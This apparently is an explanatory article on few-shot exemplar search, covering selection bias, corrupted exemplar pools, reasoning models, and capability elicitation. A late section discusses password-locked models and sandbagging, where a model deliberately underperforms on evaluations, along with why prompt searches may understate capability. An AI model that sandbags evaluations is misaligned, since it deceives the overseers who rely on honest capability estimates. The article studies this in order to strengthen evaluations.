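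An evaluator can also estimate how large a gain luck alone would produce. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) did this using the question-by-question differences between each selected candidate and the starting prompt. With 20 comparisons on 50 math questions, the best of 20 candidates with no real advantage would typically appear 6.2 points better, and more than 9.8 points better one time in twenty. A smaller gain is weak evidence of improvement. In one of the study's runs, the search accepted a single edit that raised the score on the selection questions by 0.8 points but lowered the test score by 6.2 points.

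Cross-validation is useful when labels are too scarce for a separate test set, and Wan and colleagues suggest trying it in prompt searches. With 100 labelled questions, the evaluator divides them into five groups of 20, runs the search on four groups, scores the winner on the fifth, and repeats this until each group has been the test set once. Because the five runs may select different prompts, the average score estimates how well the search procedure works rather than any single prompt. This requires five searches, which a tight query budget may not allow.

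After random search, the evaluator can estimate a winning prompt's score on unseen questions without new model calls, provided they have saved the result of every prompt on every question. They pick the best prompt using half the validation questions and record its score on the other half, then repeat this with the halves swapped and average the two scores. This works because random search draws its candidates without using any scores, so the second half does not influence the choice. Mutation and EASE use scores from all the validation questions to decide which exemplar sets to try next, so splitting their saved results afterwards would not remove the bias.

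## When does the choice of exemplars change the score most?

In Wu and colleagues' comparison, the choice of exemplars had the largest effect on "diff", the task of subtracting one number from another, which GPT-3.5 Turbo could almost certainly already do. Random sets of five exemplars averaged 6.5% on the validation questions. The sets found by random search, mutation and EASE scored 100% on both the validation and test questions. The sets chosen by five other methods (the cosine and BM25 shortlists and the determinant, MMD and optimal-transport rules) scored 2% on the test questions.

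The task comes from Honovich, Shaham and colleagues (2022), in *Instruction Induction*. Each exemplar is a pair of lines:

```
Input: 32 22
Output: 10
```

The prompt contains five such pairs, then two new numbers and an empty output line. It has no minus sign and no instruction.

### What the subtraction exemplars may have supplied

Five worked subtractions can't have taught GPT-3.5 to subtract, so the successful sets probably helped in some other way. They may have shown which operation to perform, since "32 22" on its own could equally mean adding the numbers or comparing them. Or they may have shown what form the answer should take, since Honovich and colleagues score replies by matching strings and "32 − 22 = 10" might count as wrong. Both explanations are inferences, and the scores alone don't show which is right.

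Poor arithmetic is unlikely to explain these failures. The five methods scored exactly 2% on subtraction in all three runs, and exactly 2% on the companion task, "sum", where the exemplars look like "22 10" followed by "32". Arithmetic slips would have varied from one exemplar set to the next, so the identical scores suggest that the model failed in the same way almost every time.

The examples were clear enough for people. Honovich and colleagues showed annotators five examples of each task, and at least four out of five annotators described the rule correctly on every task except picking the larger of two animals.

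Random search could easily find a good exemplar set here. Suppose each set either works completely or not at all, so that 6.5% of sets work. Then 165 random draws would include about 11 that work. The 165 sets tried from the cosine shortlist were drawn from only ten examples, and all of them failed. If each had an independent 6.5% chance of working, the chance of all 165 failing would be about one in 65,000. The ten examples most similar to the validation questions evidently lacked whatever the successful sets had in common.

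Addition followed the same pattern, with random sets averaging 12.5%.

### Does selection matter less on familiar tasks?

Wu and colleagues propose that the choice of exemplars matters less the more a model has already learned about the task. Random sets averaged 64.7% on the 24 ordinary language tasks, which probably appeared in GPT-3.5's training data, and 17.6% on the unfamiliar ones, such as the number rule. EASE raised the average by 20.3 points on the ordinary tasks and 42.8 points on the unfamiliar ones.

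Some of that difference arises because tasks have different amounts of room to improve. A task where random exemplars already score 90% can't gain more than ten points. To account for this, the last column of the table divides each gain by the gap between the random average and 100%.

| Tasks | Average random set | EASE | Gain | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 ordinary tasks | 64.7% | 85.0% | 20.3 | 58% |
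| Ordinary tasks without addition and subtraction | 69.7% | 83.6% | 13.9 | 46% |
| 24 unfamiliar conditions | 17.6% | 60.4% | 42.8 | 52% |
| The 4 unfamiliar tasks with clean pools | 27.2% | 65.0% | 37.8 | 52% |

By this measure, EASE closed about half of the distance in both groups. (These are validation scores, so luck accounts for part of every gain.)

Addition and subtraction fit the hypothesis poorly. GPT-3.5's training data must have contained far more arithmetic than lists to pick animals from, yet addition and subtraction produced the two largest gains of all 48 conditions, 87.5 and 93.5 points. The largest gain on an unfamiliar task was 62.5 points. The hypothesis fits better if "knowing the task" means recognising from the prompt which task it is, rather than being able to do it.

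In a more direct test, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Vicuna, an open chat model, on three of the ordinary tasks and repeated the searches as training went on. EASE's lead over random search started at about 3 to 10 points and shrank to zero. This fits the hypothesis, but the test compares two searches, and random search also keeps the best set it draws. Random search would catch up once good sets became common enough for it to find one, even if a carelessly chosen set still scored many points lower.

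They also ran both searches on three checkpoints of OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter open model whose developers published copies from different stages of training. The table shows EASE's lead over random search in percentage points.

| Task | 41,000 steps | 130,000 steps | 410,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting objects | 11.7 | 10.0 | 1.7 |
| Rating sentence similarity | 0.0 | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| Finding words by first letter | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
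| English to French | 0.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Wu and colleagues interpret this to mean that the early model is too weak to learn from exemplars, the middle one benefits most, and the late one no longer needs them. But only object counting shows a clear decline in benefit after the middle checkpoint. The drop on sentence similarity is a third of one question out of 20, and the other two tasks show no drop. The last checkpoint's best scores were between 32% and 47%, so it had not mastered these tasks. OLMo scored 0% on the unfamiliar tasks regardless of the exemplars, so a model can also be too weak for selection to matter.

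### When part of the pool is wrong

The choice of exemplars affects the score more when some labels in the pool are wrong, and the results for the number rule show how much more. The table covers pools of 100 examples. The third column gives validation scores, and the last two give test scores.

| Corrupted examples | Chance that five random exemplars are all correct | Average random set | Random search, test | EASE, test |
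|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 34.4% | 47.7% | 58.0% |
| 10% | 58% | 28.0% | 47.7% | 42.3% |
| 30% | 16% | 18.2% | 43.0% | 47.7% |
| 50% | 3% | 10.8% | 30.3% | 50.7% |
| 70% | 0.2% | 4.2% | 26.3% | 47.0% |
| 90% | 0.0003% | 0.5% | 14.0% | 39.0% |

Random search lost more than two thirds of its test score between the clean pool and the most corrupted one, while EASE lost a third. At 10% corruption, random search scored higher than EASE, so light contamination gave EASE no advantage on this task.

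The third column also shows that one wrong exemplar doesn't always ruin a prompt. If only fully correct sets worked, the average at 50% corruption would be about 3% of the clean average, or one point. The actual average was 10.8 points, which means many mixed sets must have worked at least partly.

Corrupting the exemplar pool did little harm on the shifted news topics. Random exemplar sets averaged 9.2% with a clean pool and 6.8% with 90% corruption, while EASE's test score rose from 30.3% to 36.7%. A model that ignored the exemplars and named each article's real topic would score zero on this task, because every label is shifted, and random guessing among the four topics would score 25%. The 9.2% average therefore suggests that GPT-3.5 seldom used the shifted labels even when the exemplars were correct, so incorrect exemplars could not lower the score much.

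Reversed sentiment looks similar, with a random average that stayed between 17% and 19% at every level of corruption. The reversal leaves "neutral" unchanged, so a model that ignored the exemplars would still get the neutral sentences right, and those correct answers may account for most of this average.

### More exemplars, or all of them

Making the prompt longer added little by itself to EASE's scores on unseen questions, though it could make selection less important, because a few bad exemplars would matter less among many good ones.

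When Wu and colleagues let the search choose any number of exemplars up to 50, EASE's best prompts had 45 on average for the shifted news topics and 36 for reversed sentiment. Random search's best prompts for the news topics had 25, the middle of the range. Being able to use fewer exemplars didn't help EASE, whose validation score on the news topics was 50.0%, compared with 68.3% when every prompt had exactly 50, assuming that both pools had the same 10% corruption. Varying the number also makes the search space larger, and the query budget did not increase.

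If the context window is long enough, an evaluator can include every exemplar in the pool and choose only their order. In Wan and colleagues' tests on Gemini 1.5 Flash, using the whole pool (roughly 38 exemplars on a typical task) scored lower than using three exemplars found by random search. The difference was 2.8 points with the original instruction, 3.8 with a repeatedly paraphrased instruction, and 1.0 with an instruction rewritten from the model's errors.

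So including the extra 35 exemplars helped less than using 32 prompt evaluations to choose three, and it made every prompt longer and more expensive. One likely reason is that the whole pool includes every exemplar that reached the right answer through bad reasoning. The result may not hold for pools with checked labels, such as Luo and Deshwal's, where the full set beat random search on Qwen3-8B.

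### Correct exemplars that hurt

Exemplars can lower the score sharply even when all their labels are correct. Qiu and colleagues edited exemplars for the SST-2 film-review task while keeping them correct. With 32 ordinary exemplars, Llama-2-7B scored 96.4% and Llama-3.1-8B scored 98.2%. When all 32 were negated and relabelled to match, the scores fell to 56.9% and 66.0%. The largest Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models, both from 2026 families, were almost unaffected.

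In a control experiment, Qiu and colleagues replaced exemplars with neutral statements such as "The sun rises in the east", and accuracy fell only slightly. The harm from negated exemplars therefore doesn't come from losing good exemplars or from confusion about the task, and the prompts also explicitly told the models to judge sentiment. This fits the explanation that the models learn from the negated exemplars to reverse sentiment.

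Text-based rules would have trouble avoiding such exemplars. The edited reviews had an average cosine similarity of 0.92 to the originals, and 93% of the top eight examples retrieved by BM25 were the same before and after the edits. A search that scores prompts on ordinary validation questions could detect the problem, because the harmful sets would score badly.

The position of the edited exemplars also mattered, but its effect differed between models. The table shows accuracy when 28 of the 32 exemplars were edited.

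| Edited exemplars | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random positions | 72.9% | 88.6% | 93.1% |
| The first 28 | 70.1% | 85.2% | 93.6% |
| The last 28 | 58.1% | 92.8% | 98.9% |

Qiu and colleagues emphasise Llama-2-7B, which did worst when the edited exemplars came last, nearest to the question, while the other two models did best in that order. A rule such as "put the most reliable exemplars last" would have helped Llama-2-7B and hurt the other two.

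The losses were smaller on harder tasks. In ProverQA, a model must decide whether a conclusion follows from a list of facts, and the edits added distracting facts and shuffled the rest. On the hard level, editing the eight exemplars lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score from 57.8% to 51.9%, slightly below the model's 53.0% with no exemplars. Qwen3.5-27B's score fell from 87.1% to 86.6%.

### Do exemplars still help the models of 2026?

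In the same experiment, Qiu and colleagues also ran each model without exemplars, which shows how much ordinary exemplars add. They tested eight models at two levels of difficulty, and eight unedited exemplars with written reasoning raised accuracy in 14 of the 16 cases. The average gain was 11.8 points for the four older models, from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, and 4.7 points for the four newer ones. The smallest newer model accounted for over half of the newer group's total gain.

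| Model | Medium level, none → eight exemplars | Hard level, none → eight exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, 4B | 65.5% → 85.2% | 61.5% → 70.2% |
| Gemma 4, 31B | 90.2% → 91.5% | 87.3% → 85.9% |
| Qwen3.5, 9B | 83.8% → 86.9% | 73.3% → 71.5% |
| Qwen3.5, 27B | 89.0% → 92.1% | 82.0% → 87.1% |

The two losses are under two points each, so they may be noise. Exemplars still helped most of these models, but they no longer determined whether a model failed or succeeded.

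Exemplars do worse with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer and mostly acquire this ability through reinforcement learning. DeepSeek, the Chinese company that released the open reasoning model R1 in January 2025, warned in its report that "few-shot prompting consistently degrades performance", but that sentence doesn't include the size of the effect. *Few-Shot Prompting*, by tnn1t1s, singles it out as a bold claim. According to *From Harm to Help* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek tested R1 without exemplars for this reason, and OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models advises against prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning.

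*From Medprompt to o1* (2024), an early test of OpenAI's closed model o1-preview on medical exam questions, gave weaker evidence in the same direction. With a plain prompt, o1-preview beat GPT-4 with Medprompt, a system that combines exemplars with model-written reasoning. Adding exemplars made o1-preview worse in some cases.

Wang and colleagues asked whether the exemplars were too poor for such models, since many standard ones date from when models were weaker. They took exemplars from a collection of 114,000 problems with long, high-quality solutions by R1, and chose those whose embeddings were nearest to each test question's. They tested five open models, two of which had been trained on R1's reasoning, which is similar in style to the exemplars. The questions came from AIME 2025, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

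Adding exemplars lowered accuracy on both benchmarks for every model, including the largest, which has 32 billion parameters. Accuracy fell further as the number of exemplars grew. On AIME, one exemplar lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA, one exemplar lowered it by 1 to 5%, and three by 4 to 8%.

Wang and colleagues give two explanations. A model may treat a similar-looking exemplar as the same problem and copy its steps, or it may fail to carry over the useful method. They give a convincing example of the second. The test problem forbade choosing three chairs in a row, and the exemplar showed how to turn a rule about neighbours into a list of forbidden patterns. The model imposed a stricter rule, that no two chosen chairs could be adjacent, instead of making its own list.

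Their example of copying is less convincing. The problem was to arrange the digits 1 to 8 into a number divisible by 22, and the model concluded that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions must each add up to 18. This is correct, although Wang and colleagues treat it as an idea wrongly borrowed from the exemplar. The eight digits add up to 36, so the difference between the two sums must be even. Divisibility by 11 also requires the difference to be a multiple of 11, so it is either 0 or 22. A difference of 22 would need four of the digits to add up to 7, but four different digits add up to at least 10. If the model made a mistake, it was elsewhere, perhaps in forgetting that the last digit must be even.

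*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* also tried exemplars built from the answers of strong models, including R1, and found no improvement in mathematical reasoning. Its models tended to ignore the exemplars and follow the instruction, whereas Wang and colleagues describe models that copied too much. Both findings could be right, because models are more likely to copy from long solutions to nearly identical problems than from a standard set of examples. If so, choosing exemplars by similarity, which helped GPT-3, may work particularly badly for reasoning models.

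Under either explanation, a fixed set of exemplars could still help. Wang and colleagues chose exemplars by embedding and never used validation scores to reject the bad ones, so their results are stronger evidence against retrieval than against search. An evaluator who runs a search on a reasoning model should make one of the candidates a prompt with no exemplars, which uses one prompt evaluation.

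Using fewer exemplars doesn't always replace that check. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026) tested small models that take images as well as text. In three of them, the first exemplar caused 86% to 100% of the total accuracy loss. In two others, it caused at most 2%, and accuracy fell gradually as their replies became malformed.

Exemplars can help a reasoning model if they are removed from the prompt before it answers. In Wang and colleagues' method, the model compares the exemplar's problem with the new one, notes which techniques should carry over, and solves the new problem from those notes alone. With an added step in which the model revises its reasoning, the method raised the scores of the 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's reasoning by 12.0 points on AIME and 4.8 on GPQA, compared with no exemplars.

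The basic method also raised the AIME score of GPT-4.1, a closed model without built-in long reasoning, from 34% to 48%. The closed reasoning model o1-mini gained 2.7 points, which is less than one of the competition's 30 problems. Each question takes several rounds of generation instead of one, so a budget counted in prompt evaluations would understate how much generation the method uses.

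## What does the best score found say about what the model can do?

The best prompt's score on fresh questions is a lower bound on the model's capability. The model can reach that score with that prompt, even if it does badly with others. A low best score doesn't show that the model can't do the task, because the search may have missed a better prompt.

### What a success and a failure prove

The bound has to allow for luck on the test questions. If the model answers 70 of 100 fresh questions correctly with the selected prompt, its accuracy with that prompt on all the task's questions is very probably at least 62% (a one-sided 95% limit).

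A failed random search limits how common good exemplar sets can be. If a share q of the sets work, the chance that N random draws all miss them is (1 − q)ᴺ. With N = 165, that chance is 5% when q is 1.8%, so an evaluator whose 165 draws all failed can be fairly confident that fewer than 1.8% of the sets work. With five exemplars from a pool of 100, about 160 million ordered sets could still work. After only 32 failures, the limit on q is 8.9%.

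This limit applies only to random draws from the whole pool. On the subtraction task, all 165 sets from the cosine shortlist failed, although random search found sets that scored 100%. The limit also applies only to the kind of prompt that the search tried, not to prompts that add an instruction, use other examples or ask for written reasoning.

### When the exemplars teach the task

A high test score can be ambiguous because the exemplars may have supplied the ability that the evaluator wanted to measure. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) informally distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model "exhibits" a capability if it answers well on a representative set of inputs, and "possesses" it if it does so under some reasonable prompt. A prompt is reasonable if it doesn't effectively provide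 the capability itself. For translating single French words, a request to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but a prompt containing a French-English dictionary is not.

By this standard, the subtraction exemplars elicited an ability that GPT-3.5 already had, while the exemplars for the number rule taught the model the rule itself. Two of them pair 172 with −682 and 47 with −182, which gives the line y = −4x + 6. No model could know before reading the prompt that the task used this rule. The model still had to work it out from a few pairs and apply it to a new number, so the score measures learning from the prompt, not prior knowledge of the rule.

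When sentiment labels are reversed, the model relies on prior ability to recognise that a review is hostile, but it has to learn from the exemplars to call it "very positive". A low score doesn't show which part failed. Running the same sentences with their ordinary labels would help separate the two.

Another useful control is a prompt that describes the task but contains no exemplars. If it scores as high as the exemplars do, the model didn't need them to learn anything beyond that description. The evaluator should also check whether any exemplar contains the answer to a test question, as happened when GPT-3 was asked about Zeus. Five fixed exemplars can reveal only a few answers, but the number could be large in a prompt with hundreds of exemplars.

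### The same search on four models

Wu and colleagues used EASE to choose five exemplars for three models besides GPT-3.5 Turbo. These are the test scores on their unfamiliar tasks, with 10% of the pool corrupted.

| Task | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo with vision | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number rule | 42.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 51.3% |
| Pig Latin variant | 48.0% | 77.7% | 83.7% | 14.3% |
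| Shifted news topics | 30.3% | 25.7% | 25.7% | 32.7% |
| Reversed sentiment | 31.3% | 28.3% | 13.3% | 24.0% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo has the highest average, 38.0%, against 32.9% for GPT-4 Turbo. If these scores measured capability, the older and weaker model would be more capable, and GPT-4 would be unable to infer a straight line from examples.

Wu and colleagues suggest that differences between versions of GPT-4, some of which did badly at mathematics, are part of the explanation. They may be right, but the search also had little chance of succeeding, because nearly every score was zero and the predictor had almost nothing to learn from. In each run, the best set that EASE found for GPT-4 Turbo got at most one of the 20 validation questions right. GPT-4 may also have misread the task or replied in a form that the scoring rule rejected. Reading a few dozen of its replies would be a quick way to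 check, and an evaluator should do this before reporting any score near zero.

The prompts had no instruction, so adding one is an obvious next step. On GPT-3.5, letting EASE choose an instruction along with the exemplars raised the test score on 13 of 23 tasks, lowered it on six and left it unchanged on four. The largest gain was on the second-letter task, where the score rose from 48% to 100%. The 48% was a correct lower bound on what GPT-3.5 could do, but a very poor estimate of it. On the shifted news topics the score rose from 30% to 51%, probably because an instruction can state a relabelling that is hard to infer from five examples.

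The fall on rhyming, from 98% to 68%, doesn't lower the estimate of GPT-3.5's capability, because the prompt without the instruction still works. But an evaluator who had tried only the combined search would have reported 68%. Adding a component to the search makes more prompts possible without guaranteeing that the search will return a better one.

### Models with a known hidden ability

A model's full capability is normally unknown, so we can't check how far a search fell short of it. Greenblatt and colleagues built models whose full capability they knew. They fine-tuned open models of about 7 billion parameters to answer well when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. (Fine-tuning trains a model further on new examples, which changes its weights.) They then tried to recover the good answers without the password.

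Their main experiments covered programming problems, competition mathematics, explanations of errors in code, and the multiple-choice questions of MMLU. On the tasks with long answers, further fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. A model can't learn to program from one worked solution, so it must already have had the ability. MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a single-letter answer contains much less information than a full solution.

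The MMLU experiment bears most directly on exemplars. Every prompt contained one exemplar with a correct answer, and the researchers had trained the model to answer badly despite it. Greenblatt and colleagues conclude that few-shot prompting is sometimes not enough to restore a model's performance, while fine-tuning usually is. They didn't design these models to resist clever prompts, though, so the experiments don't show how often a prompt search would succeed.

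Fine-tuning had limits too:

- Demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama 7B, often left the locked model far below its performance with the password, however many the researchers used.
- When they had no demonstrations and could only mark answers right or wrong, reinforcement learning recovered most of the ability on programming and code explanations. It did poorly on mathematics when the model started from answers that were almost never right, because there was too little success to reinforce.
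- In a small artificial task, models trained from the start to hide an ability needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that learned to hide it later.

A lack of early successes can stop a prompt search too, as it probably did when EASE ran on GPT-4 Turbo.

Real models may also be harder to unlock than these artificial ones. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that password-locked models may be easier to elicit than models that sandbag, or deliberately underperform, because of goals that emerged in training or because they reason about their situation. Greenblatt and colleagues say that overcoming an ordinary elicitation failure may take more data than removing a deliberate lock, if good answers are less prominent among the outputs the model has learned.

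An evaluator with only black-box access can't run this check unless the provider offers fine-tuning. A score from prompting alone is evidence about what people can get from the model by sending it text, but people who hold the weights may be able to get more.

### How much elicitation is enough?

The best score found is only a lower bound on what the model can do, which is a serious problem for anyone arguing that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) requires either elicitation that brings performance close to the model's ceiling or a sound way to extrapolate from the observed score to that ceiling, and it describes this as hard to achieve and verify. Elicitation techniques improve so quickly that no fixed list of steps would remain sufficient.

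A more practical standard compares the evaluator's effort with that of the people who might misuse the model. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind argue that if a developer's own staff try to misuse a model and fail, this does not by itself show that outsiders would fail too, since a bad actor may put in much more effort. They therefore propose giving the people who test safeguards extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards.

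*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes another developer's safety framework, which similarly ties the resources spent on elicitation to those available to the relevant threat actors. The framework counts fine-tuning, prompt optimisation and access to tools as elicitation. The reviewers gave the framework 75% on this criterion. They wanted to know what resources the developer assumed those actors had and how much computing power it would use for fine-tuning.

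The searches in this field are small by this standard. With short exemplars, the 3,300 model calls of one EASE search would have cost roughly a dollar on GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2024. An attacker could afford to repeat the search many times with different pools and instructions. A search of this size may be reasonable for choosing a prompt for a product, but if it fails to make the model do something dangerous, that is weak evidence that nobody could.

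*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) recommends setting the capability threshold conservatively. If 60% on some test would be worrying, for instance, a developer could require further safeguards at 45%, to allow for better prompts that the evaluators missed. It also recommends that evaluators document how they elicited the capability, and give the report and the transcripts of individual runs to independent reviewers. A reviewer could then notice a bad format or an untried approach, though this wouldn't prove that the search was thorough.

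### Compute spent on each question

A prompt search uses its query budget before the test, but the score also depends on how much text the model may produce and how many attempts it gets on each test question. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured this at the UK AI Security Institute in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, from Opus 4 to GPT-5.4, much larger token budgets than usual on five benchmarks. The models could resubmit answers, and summaries of earlier work let them continue past the normal length limit.

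| Benchmark | Typical budget per attempt | Expanded budget | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 tokens | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
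| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on FrontierMath are uncertain because the test used only 12 problems. Still, low scores on some benchmarks clearly reflected the token limit as well as the model. On two other cybersecurity evaluations, most models were still improving at the largest budgets, 50 and 100 million tokens. Newer models generally reached higher scores with large budgets, so tests with a small fixed budget may increasingly understate progress.

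On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model resubmit answers added 9.3 points without feedback and 25.2 points when evaluators told it whether each answer was correct. Both figures count a question as solved if any submitted answer was right. Someone without the answer key would have to pick one answer, and scoring only the first or last submission lowered the results on most benchmarks. The larger figure is relevant where an attacker can check for success, for example by seeing whether a break-in worked, but it would mislead someone who wants a single reliable answer.

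McFadyen and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on what simple methods can elicit. They recommend plotting capability against compute, stating the protocol, and comparing models at equal budgets over a wide range. The same reasoning applies to exemplar search, where the natural horizontal axis is the number of model calls the search used.

### Estimating the best possible prompt

If scores level off as search effort increases, the shape of the curve might show how much improvement remains. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) try to estimate the score of the best prompt that a search could have found. They break prompts into units, short pieces of text such as "no filler words" that reliably improve the results. They then run a search that combines units into prompts, and finally estimate how many useful units the search missed.

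The estimate borrows a species-counting method from ecology, as Xin and colleagues did for exemplars. With S distinct units found, f₁ of them exactly once and f₂ exactly twice, the estimated total is

N = S + f₁(f₁ − 1) / (2(f₂ + 1)).

Suppose a search has found 40 units, 12 of them once and 6 of them twice. The formula adds 12 × 11 / 14, or about 9, for an estimated total of 49. Spangher and colleagues then fit a curve to the score as the number of units grows, and extend it to that total. If the curve gives 70% for 40 units and 72% for 49, more searching could raise the score by about two percentage points.

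When they tested the forecasts partway through a search, the error was about 5%. An evaluator can therefore use the forecasts to decide when to stop, rather than relying on a feeling that the search was long enough. At equal budgets, their search matched or beat existing prompt optimisers on six benchmarks, by up to 14%.

But calling the result an "upper bound" overstates it. The formula tends to underestimate the number of missing units, which would make the estimated ceiling too low. The estimate also covers only units that the chosen sources could have produced, and it leaves out changes that can't be divided into units, such as the tone of a prompt. One unseen unit with an unusually large effect would make the forecast wrong. An evaluator can use the result to estimate how much more the same kind of search would find, but not to prove that a model lacks an ability.

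The method isn't a direct answer for exemplars either, because each one's effect depends on the other exemplars in the prompt and on their order. Spangher and colleagues asked whether examples could convey concepts that models failed to pass to one another in words, and found only limited evidence that examples helped.

### When tuning the prompts changes the ranking

Benchmarks usually give every model the same prompt, so if that prompt suits some models better than others, the ranking partly reflects the choice of prompt. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) compared the standard prompts of HELM, a widely used evaluation framework, with several alternatives. One was DSPy's random search over sets of up to three exemplars, with 16 trials for each model and benchmark. The table shows average accuracy over seven benchmarks of reasoning,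 mathematics and medicine.

| Model | Standard prompt | Step-by-step reasoning, no exemplars | Random search for exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 70.9% | 72.7% | 73.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8% | 69.4% | 69.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4% | 66.2% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o | 61.0% | 65.7% | 65.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2% | 64.0% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.8% | 59.0% | 60.3% |

Nearly all of the gain came from having the model reason before it answered. Searching for exemplars after that changed the averages by between −0.1 and 1.3 points. Evaluators should therefore try changes like this that need few queries before they use their query budget to search for exemplars.

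The rankings changed on five of the seven benchmarks when Aali and colleagues gave each model its best prompting method. On GSM8K, GPT-4o went from three points behind Gemini 2.0 Flash to more than six ahead. On MMLU-Pro, the small Qwen3 model scored 20 points below Llama 3.3 70B with the standard prompt but matched it when each model used its best method. Some other reversals were tiny, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet passing o3-mini by 0.6 points on a test of medical calculations, well within the margin of error. Choosing each model's best method by its test score also slightly inflates the best scores through luck.

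Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization before Evaluation*, found larger changes in the rankings of five unnamed models from 2024. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if every pair of models keeps its order, 0 if as many pairs reverse as stay, and −1 if all reverse. After they optimised instructions and exemplars for each model, tau averaged 0.36 over three public benchmarks. It was 0.80 on MMLU, where one pair in ten switched, and −0.11 on GSM8K, where the new order was almost unrelated to the old one. When they optimised only the instructions, tau averaged 0.23 over eight datasets.

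On GSM8K, an open model with 8 billion parameters moved into first place after optimisation, ahead of three closed models and an open one with 123 billion. It may have been the best model when given a suitable prompt, or the optimiser may have worked poorly for the others. Sadjoli and colleagues ran each optimisation only once, so they can't tell repeatable changes from luck. They also left out reasoning models.

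More recent models can also change rank when their prompts are optimised. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tested eight models on 559 chess puzzles before and after optimisation by six methods. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite scored below Luna and Muse before optimisation and above both afterwards. No optimiser was best for every model, so using the same one for all of them may still favour some.

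A comparison is unfair if only one model gets a tuned prompt. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) found that giving one embedding model its best prompt while leaving the others with their defaults was enough to change its rank. A developer could gain places on a leaderboard this way without improving the model.

Equal query budgets remove that advantage, but one model's score may still be closer to its ceiling than the other's. If model A scores 70% after a search and model B scores 65%, both figures are lower bounds, and B may still be capable of more than A. The result shows only that A did better after this amount of this kind of search, which may be what matters to someone choosing a model for a product.

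### What a report should state

To judge a lower bound, readers need a description of the search that produced it. For example, these are the details of Wu and colleagues' search on the number rule.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and version | GPT-3.5 Turbo, version 1106 |
| Pool | 100 labelled pairs, 10% of them deliberately wrong |
| Prompt | Five exemplars, no instruction |
| Strategy | EASE, three independent runs |
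| Candidates scored | 165 ordered sets per run, out of about nine billion |
| Query budget | 165 × 20 = 3,300 model calls per run |
| Validation score of the winner | 73.3% |
| Test score of the winner | 42.3%, with a standard error of 0.9 points |
| Score against budget | Validation score of 73.3% after 3,300 calls and 76.7% after 10,000 |

A report should lead with the test score, since much of the winning prompt's validation score can be luck. It should also give the test scores of an average random set and of a prompt without exemplars, to show what the search added. If the exemplars came from a stronger model, or a second model rewrote the instruction, the report should name that model and count its calls separately.

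After a random search, a curve of score against budget needs no further model calls. Sort the N saved validation scores from lowest to highest, s₁ to s_N. The average best score that a smaller search of n prompts would have found is

Σ sᵢ · C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n), summing over i from n to N,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The factor C(i − 1, n − 1) counts the groups of n prompts in which prompt i comes out on top. With five scores of 40%, 50%, 50%, 60% and 80%, the curve runs 56%, 65%, 71%, 76% and 80% for searches of one to five prompts. It is still climbing at the end, so a larger search would probably have reported a higher validation score.

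An evaluator can also take the best prompt found after, say, 20, 80 and 165 prompt evaluations, run each on the test set, and add the scores to the graph. Luck in the search doesn't inflate these scores. This is safe as long as the evaluator decides in advance to report the last of these prompts. For mutation and EASE, where each candidate depends on earlier scores, the graph should show the best prompt at each stage of the actual run.

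A report of a failed search needs the same details. For GPT-4 Turbo on the number rule, it would state that EASE tested 165 sets of five exemplars in each of three runs, without an instruction, and that the selected sets scored 0% on the test. Another evaluator could then see that the model was never told to look for a rule.
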